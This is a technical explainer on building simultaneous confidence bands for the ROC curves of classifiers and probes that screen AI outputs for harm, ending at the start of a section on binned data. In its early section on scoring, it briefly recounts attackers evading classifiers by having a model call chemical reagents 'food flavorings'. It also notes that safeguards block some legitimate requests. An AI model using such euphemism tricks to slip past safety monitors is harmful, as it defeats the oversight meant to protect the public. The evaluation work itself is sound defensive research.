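# Uniform confidence bands for the ROC curves of classifiers that screen AI outputs for harm

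## What do a safety classifier's ROC curve and a confidence band around it show?

A safety classifier screens the text that an AI system produces by giving each output a score that should rise with the likelihood of harm. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags outputs that score above it and passes the rest. Whatever the threshold, some harmful outputs will usually score below it and some harmless ones above it. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots this trade-off for all thresholds. It began in radar work during the Second World War, as Martínez-Camblor, Pérez-Fernández and Corral recount in *Efficient non-parametric confidence bands for ROC curves* (2016), and medical researchers now use it widely to judge diagnostic tests.

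An evaluator can only estimate a classifier's true ROC curve from a finite test set, and another test set would have given a somewhat different estimate. A confidence band is a region around the estimated curve that shows this uncertainty. It is called a uniform band, also called a simultaneous band, if it has a stated probability, commonly 95%, of containing the whole true curve.

### From an output to a score

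A classifier may evaluate the output alone or together with its prompt. The choice matters because some harmful text looks innocent by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made the harm hard to detect from the answer alone. The Anthropic researchers therefore built an "exchange" classifier, which evaluates the answer alongside its prompt. People hired to break the safeguards found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against an older pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. The new rate is about half the old one, but it is uncertain because it is based on only two vulnerabilities.

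A guard that sees the prompt as context can learn to classify the prompt and ignore the answer. This happened in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), where nearly every harmful answer in the training data was harmful from its first word. When tested on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, the guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, and the team had to train it further on such pairs.

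The scores often come from a guard model, a language model that developers retrain for this task. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one made by cutting a larger language model down to 18 layers and replacing the part that writes text with two scoring heads, one for user requests and one for responses. Each head returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per category of harm. Scores can also come from a probe, which needs much less computation. A probe is a small classifier whose input is the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes anyway as it writes. Cunningham's team trained one on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and reported that it required effectively no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for Google's Gemini models, although these screen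 prompts rather than outputs.

Other guards write out their verdict. Llama Guard produces "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (a token is the unit in which language models read and write). A bare verdict gives one detection rate and one false-alarm rate, which make a single point rather than a curve. *TWGuard* (2026) produces a curve by using the probability of that first token as the score and varying the threshold. This works less well for models that reason before they answer, because their probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so a higher threshold loses many true detections along with the false alarms. As a result, classifiers that look equal at one setting can differ widely elsewhere on the curve. Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, on harmful requests. At default settings, the two had almost the same F1, a figure that combines detection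 with precision (88.8% for Iris and 88.5% for DeepSeek). When the team set each threshold to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%.

An ROC curve requires one score per output, but several of these systems produce more than one. Ovalle and colleagues use the largest of the 14 category scores. Lenin and colleagues compute a probability of harm at every token of the answer and flag the answer if the probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two in a row. This rule has two thresholds, so it gives a curve only once someone chooses how to vary them together. For monitors that run during generation, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a false alarm as an alarm at any step of a safe output, which amounts to scoring each output by its most alarming step.

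The part of the ROC curve that matters depends on what a flag does, because an operator can tolerate far more false alarms from a stage that only escalates than from one that refuses. Iris screens logged conversations, and its flags send them to a human reviewer. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a high probe score sends the exchange to a second classifier that uses more compute, and the system refuses only if the combined score is flagged. When this system ran silently on live traffic for a month, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a block can come before the answer begins or partway through it. By default a less capable Claude model then answers instead, but if the user has switched that option off, the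 conversation pauses. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards also stop some legitimate requests.

### Error rates, prevalence and precision

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate (TPR), sensitivity or recall, is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of harmless outputs that the classifier flags. The operating point is the pair of detection and false-alarm rates at the threshold in use.

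In a hypothetical test set of 200 harmful and 20,000 harmless outputs, a classifier flags 180 of the harmful outputs and 20 of the harmless ones at one threshold, so its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 0.1%. A false-alarm rate that low is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues tuned several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

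Neither rate depends on how common harm is, but a reviewer's workload does. Prevalence is the share of harmful outputs in the traffic that the classifier screens, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact harmful. With prevalence π, detection rate D and false-alarm rate A,

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)A).

Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is harmful. Then a million outputs contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The classifier catches 90 of the harmful outputs and flags about 1,000 of the harmless ones.

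| | Invented test set | One million live outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 200 | 100 |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Harmless outputs | 20,000 | 999,900 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 20 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 90% | about 8% |

In live traffic, eleven of every twelve flags are false, even though the classifier has the same two error rates that gave 90% precision on the test set. Precision falls because harmful outputs make up about 1% of the test set, a hundred times their share in traffic. Evaluators enrich test sets with harmful outputs because they would otherwise have to label some two million live outputs to find 200 harmful ones. But they then have to recompute precision for the prevalence in live traffic.

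Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, evaluated a commercial filter that screens users' messages, using a test set that was about half harmful. For payment fraud in English, the filter flagged 84.9% of the harmful messages and none of the harmless ones, so its precision on the test set was 100%. But the test included little more than a hundred harmless messages, and zero false alarms among so few is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.2%. Using that upper limit and the lower limit for detection, and assuming that 1% of messages are harmful, Tuzhykov calculated a precision of 19.5%.

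An operator can use the same arithmetic to bound the false-alarm rate, but not the detection rate, without any labels. Every false alarm is a flag, so if a system flags 0.05% of its traffic and harm is rare, its false-alarm rate cannot be much above 0.05%.

### The curve and its steps

Write F_neg(c) for the share of harmless outputs that score at or below c, and F_pos(c) for the same share among harmful outputs. The ROC curve gives the detection rate R at each false-alarm rate t:

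R(t) = 1 − F_pos(F_neg⁻¹(1 − t)).

In the formula, F_neg⁻¹(1 − t) is the threshold that leaves a share 1 − t of the harmless outputs below it, so the false-alarm rate is t. F_pos at that threshold is the share of harmful outputs that also fall below it, which is the miss rate. One minus the miss rate is the detection rate. In the invented test set, a false-alarm rate of t = 0.001 puts the threshold just under the 20 highest harmless scores. Twenty of the 200 harmful outputs score at or below this threshold, so the estimate of R(0.001) is 1 − 20/200 = 0.9.

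Li and Yu (2026), in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*, write the same curve using the shares of scores above the threshold, which removes both subtractions. They use it to compare treated and untreated groups in experiments, and they stress that the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale leaves it unchanged. The same is true for classifiers. A probe's raw score and the same score rescaled into a probability give identical curves, and neither has to be an accurate probability of harm.

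The usual estimate replaces F_pos and F_neg with the shares in the test set, which turns a smooth curve into a staircase. As the threshold falls from the top of the scale, the estimated detection rate rises by 1/200, or half a percentage point, each time the threshold passes a harmful output's score. The false-alarm rate rises by 1/20,000, or 0.005 of a percentage point, each time it passes a harmless output's score. When harmful and harmless outputs tie on a score, the curve moves up and right at once. The test set therefore offers only certain false-alarm rates. A target of 0.0125%, for example, would mean flagging two and a half harmless outputs, which no threshold can do. Li and Yu reach such targets by counting a fraction of the observations that lie exactly at the threshold. At the left edge of the curve, the stretch from 0 to 0.1% false alarms, where an operator who blocks answers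 may want to be, is based on only 20 of the 20,000 harmless outputs.

### Intervals for one threshold

A pointwise interval is a confidence interval at a single threshold, or a single false-alarm rate, that the evaluator fixed in advance. Its coverage is how often it would contain the true value over repeated test sets. At a fixed threshold, the number of harmful outputs flagged follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. In the invented test set, the classifier flagged 180 of the 200 harmful outputs. The exact 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 85%, where 180 or more flags would occur only 2.5% of the time, to about 94%, where 180 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The 20 false alarms among 20,000 harmless outputs give an interval of about 0.06% to 0.15% for the false-alarm rate.

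The interval for false alarms is tiny in absolute terms, but its upper end is two and a half times its lower end, and precision changes by nearly the same ratio when harmful outputs are rare. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, pairing the worst ends of the two intervals, as Tuzhykov did, gives a precision of about 5%, and pairing the best ends gives about 13%. The harmful and harmless outputs are separate samples, so the chance that both 95% intervals are right is only guaranteed to be at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the same guarantee applies to this range of precision.

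Fixing the false-alarm rate instead of the threshold makes the detection rate harder to estimate, because the evaluator must estimate the threshold too. Li and Yu split the resulting error into two parts. One is the ordinary sampling error in the detection rate, and the other is the error in placing the threshold multiplied by the slope of the ROC curve. The slope can be steep at very low false-alarm rates. If it were 100 at the invented classifier's operating point, so that raising the false-alarm rate by 0.01 point raised the detection rate by a full point, the 95% margin on the detection rate would grow from about 4 points to about 6.

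### Why joined intervals are not a band

An evaluator who draws the whole curve usually wants to look along it, and perhaps to choose a threshold after looking. A pointwise interval gives no guarantee for that use. A simultaneous band does. It consists of a lower curve L and an upper curve U, both computed from the test set, with

P{L(t) ≤ R(t) ≤ U(t) for every t from 0 to 1} ≥ 1 − α,

where α is 0.05 for a 95% band. The words "for every t" stand inside the probability, and the whole difference from a pointwise interval lies there. The true curve R is fixed, and what varies from test set to test set is the band. Macskassy, Provost and Rosset (2005), in *ROC Confidence Bands*, spell out the meaning: draw test sets again and again, compute a band from each, and the stated share of the bands should contain the entire true curve. A band that leaves the curve at even one false-alarm rate counts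 as a failure.

Because the confidence level applies to the whole curve at once, a reader can cut the band at any point. Martínez-Camblor and colleagues note that a vertical cut at any false-alarm rate contains a valid interval for the detection rate, and that a horizontal cut at any detection rate contains one for the false-alarm rate. The confidence level does not apply to the stepped curve that the same classifier would produce on a fresh test set, because that curve has its own sampling error. Macskassy and colleagues widen their bands by a factor of √2 to allow for this error when the new test set is as large as the old one.

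Macskassy and colleagues call it "a mistake" to build a confidence band by computing a 95% interval at each false-alarm rate and joining the ends, because the resulting band will generally be too narrow. Suppose there are only two intervals, each with a 95% chance of containing the true value. The chance that both do is 95% only if the second never fails when the first holds. If the intervals were independent, the chance would be about 90% for two and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for ten.

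Estimates at neighbouring points on an ROC curve are correlated because the same harmful outputs count towards both. If the true detection rates at two fixed thresholds are 50% and 90%, the two estimates have a correlation of one third, since every output that scores above the stricter threshold also scores above the laxer one. Under the usual normal approximation, both 95% intervals then contain the true rates about 90.5% of the time, only slightly more often than if the estimates were independent.

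*Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) measures the shortfall in another field, using eight-point response curves from experiments that switch a treatment on and off over time. Separate 95% intervals covered all eight points in only about 63 to 68% of cases, close to the 66% that independence implies. Restoring 95% coverage of the whole curve took a margin of roughly 2.75 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. With eight thresholds and that multiplier, the margin around the invented classifier's 90% detection rate would grow from about 4 percentage points to almost 6.

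A whole curve has many more than eight points. The closest tested parallel is the survival curve, which cancer researchers use to show the share of patients still alive at each time after treatment. Like F_pos and F_neg, it describes a distribution, and its estimate is a staircase. Standard software joins pointwise intervals around it. Sachs, Brand and Gabriel (2022), in *Confidence bands in survival analysis*, simulated 1,000 samples of 200 patients from a known curve. The joined 95% limits contained the whole curve over the range examined in 38.8% of the samples, about as often as 18 independent 95% intervals would all contain their true values. This percentage does not transfer to classifiers, because survival data include patients whose follow-up ends early and an ROC curve combines two distributions, but joining pointwise intervals lowers coverage of the whole curve in the same way.

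The correction was moderate in a sample of 200 patients from a colon cancer trial, where Sachs and colleagues found a pointwise interval for five-year survival of 44 to 58% and a simultaneous band of 41 to 60%. A simultaneous band can still fall short of its stated coverage. In simulations of risk curves at five time points, *Cluster on the Subject, Not the Record* (2026) found that pointwise methods covered all five points in 65 to 80% of samples. The simultaneous band covered them in 88%, below its target of 95%. How close a band for an ROC curve comes to its stated coverage depends on the method of construction and on the test set.

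A simultaneous band is wider than necessary for anyone who needs just one point. An interval of 2.75 standard errors on either side covers a single value about 99.4% of the time, more than a 95% statement requires, so the exact binomial interval is the better tool for a threshold fixed before the test. A restricted-range band is a compromise that gives simultaneous coverage over a chosen range of false-alarm rates. An operator who would never accept more than 1% false alarms can replace "every t from 0 to 1" with "every t from 0 to 0.01" and avoid widening the band to cover rates that will never be used. The operator has to choose the range before looking at the curve, for the same reason that a single threshold has to be chosen beforehand. Restricting the range does not make the far left of the curve any easier to estimate. Li and Yu build their simultaneous bands only over an interior range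 and offer pointwise intervals for the extreme tail.

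## How are simultaneous bands for an ROC curve built?

At each threshold, the harmless outputs in a test set give a slightly wrong false-alarm rate, which moves the estimated ROC curve sideways, and the harmful outputs give a slightly wrong detection rate, which moves it up or down. A simultaneous band must allow for both errors at every threshold. Methods for building the band differ mainly in what they assume about the scores. Stronger assumptions can make the band much narrower, but it may miss the true curve if they are false.

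### Bounding each distribution separately

The construction with the fewest assumptions uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which dates from 1956 and which Massart sharpened in 1990. It limits how far the shares in a sample can stray from the true shares anywhere on the scale. Let F(c) be the true share of scores at or below c, and F̂(c) the same share among n observations. In the form that *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses,

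P{|F̂(c) − F(c)| > ε for some c} ≤ δ, where ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

The inequality holds for any sample size and any F, as long as the observations are independent draws from the same distribution. The evaluator applies it separately to the harmless and harmful scores. Because the two samples are independent, both bounds hold at once with probability at least (1 − δ)², which is just over 95% for δ = 0.025. With this δ, ε_pos is about 10.5 percentage points for the 200 harmful outputs in the invented test set, and ε_neg is about 1.05 points for the 20,000 harmless ones.

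A short argument turns the two bounds into a band for the curve. Take any false-alarm rate t, and let c be the threshold whose true false-alarm rate is t. The true detection rate at c is then R(t). The estimated false-alarm rate at c lies between t − ε_neg and t + ε_neg. The estimated curve R̂ never falls as the false-alarm rate rises, so the estimated detection rate at c lies between R̂(t − ε_neg) and R̂(t + ε_neg). The true detection rate is within ε_pos of the estimated one. Therefore

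R̂(t − ε_neg) − ε_pos ≤ R(t) ≤ R̂(t + ε_neg) + ε_pos.

The DKW bounds hold at all thresholds at once, so this statement holds at all false-alarm rates at once. The upper limit is the staircase moved left and up, and the lower limit is the staircase moved right and down. If the invented classifier's estimated curve reaches 98% at a false-alarm rate of 0.95%, then at a rate of 2% the lower limit is about 87.5% and the upper limit is 100%. Below a false-alarm rate of 1.05%, t − ε_neg is negative, so the lower limit is zero.

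Campbell derived nearly the same band in 1994 from Kolmogorov's work on the largest gap between a sample distribution and the true one. In the version that Macskassy and colleagues describe, the evaluator draws a rectangle around each point of the estimated curve. For 95% confidence in each class, the rectangle extends 1.36/√n above and below the point and 1.36/√m to its left and right, where n is the number of harmful outputs and m the number of harmless ones. The upper-left corners form the band's upper limit, and the lower-right corners form its lower limit. Kolmogorov's 1.36 is a large-sample value, but the DKW inequality gives √(ln(2/0.05)/2), which is also 1.36 to two decimal places, so practically the same rectangles are guaranteed to reach that confidence at any sample size.

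Multiplying the two 95% confidence levels gives about 90% for the band. Macskassy and colleagues explain that its real confidence is higher because the rectangles limit the error at each threshold, and an ROC curve does not show thresholds. If a sample overstates both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at some threshold, the estimated point moves roughly along the true curve. The true point can then lie outside its rectangle while the true curve stays inside the band.

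*Distribution-free confidence bounds for ROC curves* (Hilgers, 1991) also constructs a rectangle, without assuming a particular distribution. It derives the bounds from tolerance regions, which are ranges that contain at least a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. If the bound for each class has confidence γ, the rectangle contains both the true detection rate and the true false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold with confidence at least γ². Macskassy and colleagues classify this method as pointwise, so joining the rectangles does not give a simultaneous band.

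At the hypothetical operating point of 90% detection and 0.1% false alarms, exact binomial intervals with 97.5% confidence for each rate form a rectangle from about 84% to 94% in detection and from 0.06% to 0.16% in false alarms. The DKW rectangle with the same joint confidence is much larger, running from about 80% to 100% in detection and from zero to 1.15% in false alarms. It is wider partly because it covers every threshold, and partly because DKW allows the same error everywhere, even though a sample proportion near 0 or 1 varies much less than one near a half. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) applies DKW to the error rates of a statistical test at all thresholds and finds that this constant error allowance makes the bounds unusable at very low false-positive rates.

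An evaluator can replace DKW in the argument above with another simultaneous band for each distribution. One candidate is the Dümbgen–Wellner band, which *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) compares with DKW. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in the middle of a distribution, as DKW's does, but in proportion to (log log n)/n near the ends. Ignoring constant factors, these widths are 0.7 and about 0.01 percentage points for 20,000 harmless outputs. The resulting ROC band varies in width but keeps the distribution-free guarantee.

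### Campbell's fixed-width band

Campbell also proposed a band made by shifting the whole estimated curve a fixed distance along a line of chosen slope. Shifting it up and to the left gives the upper limit, and shifting it down and to the right gives the lower limit. The evaluator finds the distance with the bootstrap, which treats the test set as a stand-in for the population. Macskassy and colleagues draw 1,000 new test sets from the original, each the same size as the original, with replacement, so some outputs appear several times and others not at all. For each new set, they compute the ROC curve and measure its greatest distance from the original curve along the chosen slope. For a 95% band, they use the distance that 95% of the new curves stay within.

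Using the greatest distance makes the band simultaneous, because a resampled curve counts as inside only if all of it is inside. The method assumes no particular distribution for the scores, but it does assume that the resampled curves vary around the original curve as the original varies around the true curve. Macskassy and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails when the test set is too small to contain the full variety of the population. For example, a rare kind of harmful output that is missing from the test set is also missing from every resample.

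The slope matters when the classes differ in size. Campbell's ideal slope is the ratio of the standard deviation of the detection rate to that of the false-alarm rate. Macskassy and colleagues approximate this as −√(m/n), where m is the number of positives and n the number of negatives. For the invented test set this slope is −0.1, which moves the curve ten points to the left for every point up. But the formula appears to be inverted. The test set has a hundred times fewer harmful outputs than harmless ones, so the detection rate is less certain than the false-alarm rate, by a factor of ten when the two rates are equal. The slope should therefore be −√(n/m), or −10. The error would have had little effect on the simulations of Macskassy and colleagues, which drew positives and negatives with equal probability and so had a slope near −1 either way. On a test set with few harmful outputs, however,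 the printed formula would stretch the band badly, because covering a 5-point error in detection on a flat part of the curve could require a shift of as much as 50 points to the left.

Even with the right slope, the band has the same width along that slope everywhere. As with DKW, the part of the curve with the largest sampling error determines that width, including where the error is small.

### Binormal bands

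A band can be much narrower if the evaluator assumes a formula for the curve. The binormal model assumes that, perhaps after someone stretches or squeezes the score scale, the harmless and harmful scores each follow a normal distribution. The ROC curve is then

R(t) = Φ(a + bΦ⁻¹(t)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Pérez-Fernández, Martínez-Camblor and colleagues (2018), in *nsROC*, an article on software for ROC analysis, give the two parameters as a = (μ_pos − μ_neg)/σ_pos and b = σ_neg/σ_pos, with μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of each class. Plotting Φ⁻¹ of the detection rate against Φ⁻¹ of the false-alarm rate turns the curve into a straight line with intercept a and slope b.

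Ma and Hall used this fact in 1993 to borrow a band that Working and Hotelling had devised for regression lines in 1929. With x = Φ⁻¹(t), the limits on the transformed axes are

â + b̂x ± k·s(x), where s(x)² = Var(â) + 2x·Cov(â, b̂) + x²·Var(b̂).

For a 95% band, k = √(−2 ln 0.05), or about 2.45, as Macskassy and colleagues set out in an earlier version of their study. A pointwise interval would use 1.96. The same k works at every x because the line depends on only two numbers, a and b, whose estimates have an elliptical joint 95% confidence region. If the true a and b are inside the ellipse, the true line is within k·s(x) of the estimated line at every x. Applying Φ to the band's limits converts them back to detection rates.

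The band on the transformed axes is narrowest where the line's estimate is most precise, and it widens on both sides. On the ordinary ROC axes, the band narrows to a point at the bottom-left and top-right corners because every binormal curve passes through both.

Suppose that the invented classifier's harmless and harmful scores are both normal with the same standard deviation, and that the evaluator estimates both means and both standard deviations from the test set. The curve through the operating point then has b = 1 and a of about 4.37. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, s(x) is about 0.097 and the 95% band runs from about 85% to 94%. The exact interval for a single threshold fixed in advance has almost the same ends, even though the band covers the entire curve. The band can be this narrow because the normal assumption lets the evaluator use all 20,000 harmless scores to locate the highest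 0.1%, instead of only the 20 highest scores.

If the harmless scores have a heavier tail than a normal distribution, the binormal band will be just as narrow but in the wrong place. Macskassy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores of common machine-learning methods resembled asymmetric Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. On a real data set, they could not find distributions that fitted the scores well. A sharp peak alone does not rule out the binormal model, because some rescaling of the scores might make both classes normal. But if a good share of harmful outputs score above every harmless one, the true curve starts well above zero at the left edge, while the binormal curve and its band start at zero.

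Demidenko's *Confidence intervals and bands for the binormal ROC curve revisited* revises Ma and Hall's method, proposing an "ellipse-envelope" band and reporting better coverage than theirs. The software that Pérez-Fernández and colleagues describe includes this band, which assumes normal scores in both classes, according to R Documentation's *Confidence bands for ROC curves*. Rescaling the scores can therefore change the band even though it leaves the ROC curve unchanged. The version of the Ma–Hall band that Macskassy and colleagues tested avoids this problem because LABROC4, the program that fits its curve, uses only the order of the scores. Demidenko's band also surrounds the fitted binormal curve, not the staircase, so a visible difference between the two is a sign that the model does not fit.

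### Bands from the large-sample limit

Hsieh and Turnbull showed in 1996 how the estimated curve varies around the true one when both samples are large. Martínez-Camblor and colleagues state the result as

√n_pos · {R̂(t) − R(t)} → √λ · r(t) · B₁(1 − t) + B₂(1 − R(t)).

Here λ is the number of harmful outputs divided by the number of harmless ones, which is 0.01 in the invented test set. r(t) is the density of harmful scores divided by the density of harmless scores at the threshold for t, and it equals the slope of the ROC curve. B₁ and B₂ are independent Brownian bridges. A Brownian bridge is a random path that starts and ends at zero and has variance s(1 − s) at position s. In large samples, it describes √n times the gap between a sample distribution and the true one.

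The two terms are the errors that Li and Yu separate, one from placing the threshold and one from sampling the harmful outputs. Adding their variances gives

σ²(t) = λ · r(t)² · t(1 − t) + R(t){1 − R(t)}.

An evaluator could compute a pointwise interval from this variance alone. The bridges also describe how errors at different false-alarm rates move together, and a simultaneous band requires that information. The usual band is

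R̂(t) ± C · σ̂(t)/√n_pos,

where C is the value that the largest standardised error anywhere on the curve stays below in 95% of samples. Statisticians call a band of this kind studentised. It is narrow where the estimate is precise and wide where it is not, unlike the DKW and fixed-width bands.

The limit requires continuous scores and a density ratio that stays bounded over the range in question. Martínez-Camblor and colleagues argue that the band can still cover the whole interval from 0 to 1, because the result applies between 1/n and 1 − 1/n and the curve must start at 0 and end at 1. Both steps are open to doubt. The theorem concerns a fixed range, but the range from 1/n to 1 − 1/n grows with the sample size. Hsu and Lieli (2021), in *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices*, also point out that the curve starts above 0 if the largest scores belong only to positive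 cases.

Jensen, Müller and Schäfer built the first of these bands in 2000 by simulating the limit. They estimated the two densities, generated many pairs of Brownian bridges, combined each pair according to the formula, and recorded the largest standardised value from each. They took the 95th percentile of these values as C. The simulation can run over any interval of false-alarm rates, so the method can give a restricted-range band.

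Its weak point is r(t). Jensen's group estimates densities with a kernel estimator, which replaces each observed score with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps. The result depends strongly on the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth. The density of harmless scores is also the denominator of r(t), so the ratio becomes unstable where harmless scores are scarce. If a safety classifier works well, they are scarce at the high scores near the operator's threshold.

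In 2008, Horváth, Horváth and Zhou used a bootstrap to avoid density estimation. They estimated the variation of √n_pos{R̂(t) − R(t)} from how the resampled curves varied around the original, and they proved that a smoothed version of this bootstrap converges to the correct limit. They did not divide by σ(t), so a single vertical distance applies to the whole curve.

Martínez-Camblor and colleagues combined the smoothed bootstrap with division by σ(t). Their procedure has five steps:

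1. Compute the ROC curve R̂ from the test set.
2. Draw many new test sets from smoothed versions of the two score distributions, and compute the curve for each. With a normal kernel, this means resampling the scores and adding a little normal noise to each.
3. At every false-alarm rate, estimate σ(t) from the spread of the new curves. For each new curve, divide its difference from R̂ by that spread, and record the highest and the lowest value along the curve.
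4. Take an upper percentile of the highest values and a lower percentile of the lowest values. The two error probabilities must add up to 5% for a 95% band.
5. Multiply the two percentiles by the estimated standard deviation of R̂(t) at each false-alarm rate, and subtract the results from R̂ to get the lower and upper limits.

The 5% error rate need not be split equally between the lower and upper limits. The band's area is proportional to the gap between the two percentiles, so the split that minimizes this gap gives the smallest band. One limit may then fail more often than the other. An operator who cares mainly about missed harm could instead fix the split in advance so that the lower limit has a known error rate.

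Step 2 adds noise because the limit depends on densities, and an unsmoothed resample contains only the values already observed. The noise has a standard deviation s·N^(−1/5) times that of the scores, where N is the size of the smaller class and Martínez-Camblor and colleagues set s to 1. In the invented test set, N is 200, so the noise has about 35% of the standard deviation of the scores. If the harmless scores were normally distributed, the noise would raise the share of them above the operating threshold from 0.1% to about 0.175%. The method thus smooths the scores of the 20,000 harmless outputs by an amount suited to a sample of 200. Step 3 compares the new curves with the unsmoothed R̂, so the resulting shift enters the band as if it were sampling error. Martínez-Camblor and colleagues report stable results for s near 1 in most of their models, but those models had at most 200 negatives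 and no large class imbalance.

The software also has restrictions that matter for safety classifiers. Under the rules in the R Documentation, the lower limit of this band can never exceed 95%, however large the test set, so an evaluator could not use it to show that a classifier detects at least 98% of harmful outputs. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues explain that the default grid has as many intervals as there are positive cases. With 200 harmful outputs, the first false-alarm rate above zero on that grid is 0.5%, five times the invented operating point of 0.1%. The evaluator would have to request a finer grid to get any value for the band at that point.

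### Random multipliers and restricted ranges

Hsu and Lieli simulate the error of the curve without generating Brownian bridges. They begin with a formula for how much each labelled case contributes to the error in R̂(t). When the classifier is fixed, and c is the threshold for t, the contributions are approximately

- for a harmful output, {1 − R(t)}/n_pos if it scores above c, and −R(t)/n_pos otherwise;
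- for a harmless output, −r(t)(1 − t)/n_neg if it scores above c, and r(t)t/n_neg otherwise.

At each false-alarm rate t, the outputs' contributions add up to approximately R̂(t) − R(t), the error in the estimated ROC curve. The evaluator estimates these contributions over a grid of false-alarm rates in the chosen range. The multiplier bootstrap then assigns each output a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplies all of that output's contributions by it, and adds up the results at each false-alarm rate to produce one simulated error curve. Each output keeps the same random number along the whole grid, so neighbouring points on the simulated curve have the right correlation.

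The evaluator divides the simulated curve by its estimated standard deviation and records the largest absolute value in the range. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of these values is C for the studentised band. A minimum standard deviation prevents division by numbers close to zero. Over a shorter range, the simulated curves have fewer chances to reach an extreme value, so C is smaller and the band is narrower.

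The multiplier method still requires estimating r(t), but only once. Hsu and Lieli propose a weighted bootstrap that doesn't require this estimate. The evaluator gives each output a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1, such as 0 or 2 with equal probability, and recomputes the whole curve with those weights. In their work on experiments, Li and Yu instead estimate the covariance between errors at the points of a grid and draw normally distributed vectors with that covariance.

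All three methods work only on a range where the limit holds. Hsu and Lieli require the density ratio to stay bounded and away from zero. In their example with two overlapping distributions, the usable range of false-alarm rates is about 0.4% to 89%, so an operating point at 0.1% would fall outside it. Their procedure also evaluates the curve at intervals of one percentage point, and an evaluator of a safety classifier would need much finer intervals.

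Hsu and Lieli developed their theory for a different problem, which arises when someone uses the same data to train a classifier and to draw its ROC curve. Suppose a developer fits a probe to labelled outputs by logistic regression and evaluates it on those same outputs. The fitted coefficients depend on the sample, so the scores are not independent. The contributions above therefore need an additional term for the effect of the coefficients on the two error rates. In each repetition of the weighted bootstrap, the evaluator refits the probe with the random weights, which accounts for this term automatically.

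The resulting band describes the ROC curve of the probe that the developer would get from unlimited training data of the same kind. The probe that screens outputs has coefficients estimated from a finite sample, so its true curve may differ. An operator usually wants to know about the probe in use, which can be tested on separate data. Hsu and Lieli acknowledge that the standard theory then applies again, but they object that splitting the data leaves fewer cases for training and testing and makes the result depend on the split. This is a serious drawback with only 200 harmful outputs. However, their method requires a model with a limited number of parameters and well-behaved estimates. It could suit a small probe, but the theory does not justify using it for a large guard model retrained from a language model.

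### Tied scores

Many classifiers give the same score to many outputs. A guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has two possible scores, and a probability rounded to two decimal places has 101. The true curve then consists of separate points. An operator can reach a false-alarm rate between those of two adjacent points by flagging a random fraction of the outputs that tie at the threshold, and varying that fraction traces a straight line between the points.

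The DKW band remains valid when scores are tied. For the Dümbgen–Wellner band, *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* notes that ties make large values of the underlying statistic less likely than with continuous scores, so the band is conservative. The straight lines between thresholds cause no difficulty if the evaluator draws the estimated curve with the same straight lines. The error at a point between two thresholds is then a weighted average of the errors at those thresholds, so it cannot exceed the larger of them.

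Campbell's fixed-width procedure also runs unchanged, because the resampled test sets contain the same ties. Binormal methods differ in how they handle ties. LABROC4, the program behind the band that Macskassy and colleagues tested, groups tied scores and unbroken runs of one class, then treats the groups as ordered categories. It can therefore use tied data directly if there are enough distinct scores. A guard that answers with one of two words gives only one point between the corners, which is not enough to determine both a and b. Demidenko's method assumes that the scores are normally distributed, and heavy ties contradict that assumption.

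Ties harm the large-sample bands most. If scores take only a few values, they have no densities, and the ratio r(t) in Hsieh and Turnbull's limit does not exist. Hsu and Lieli exclude this case by requiring a continuous score. The smoothed bootstrap of Martínez-Camblor and colleagues still produces a band, because the added noise breaks ties at random. But the noise can also reorder outputs whose scores were close but distinct, so the resampled curves describe a classifier with noise added to its scores. An evaluator with the unrounded scores should use them.

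### Published bins

A developer may publish only how many harmful and harmless outputs fell into each range of scores. In *Sharp identification and finite-sample inference for AUC from binned data*, Xu and Tan (2026) study what can be inferred from such counts about the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

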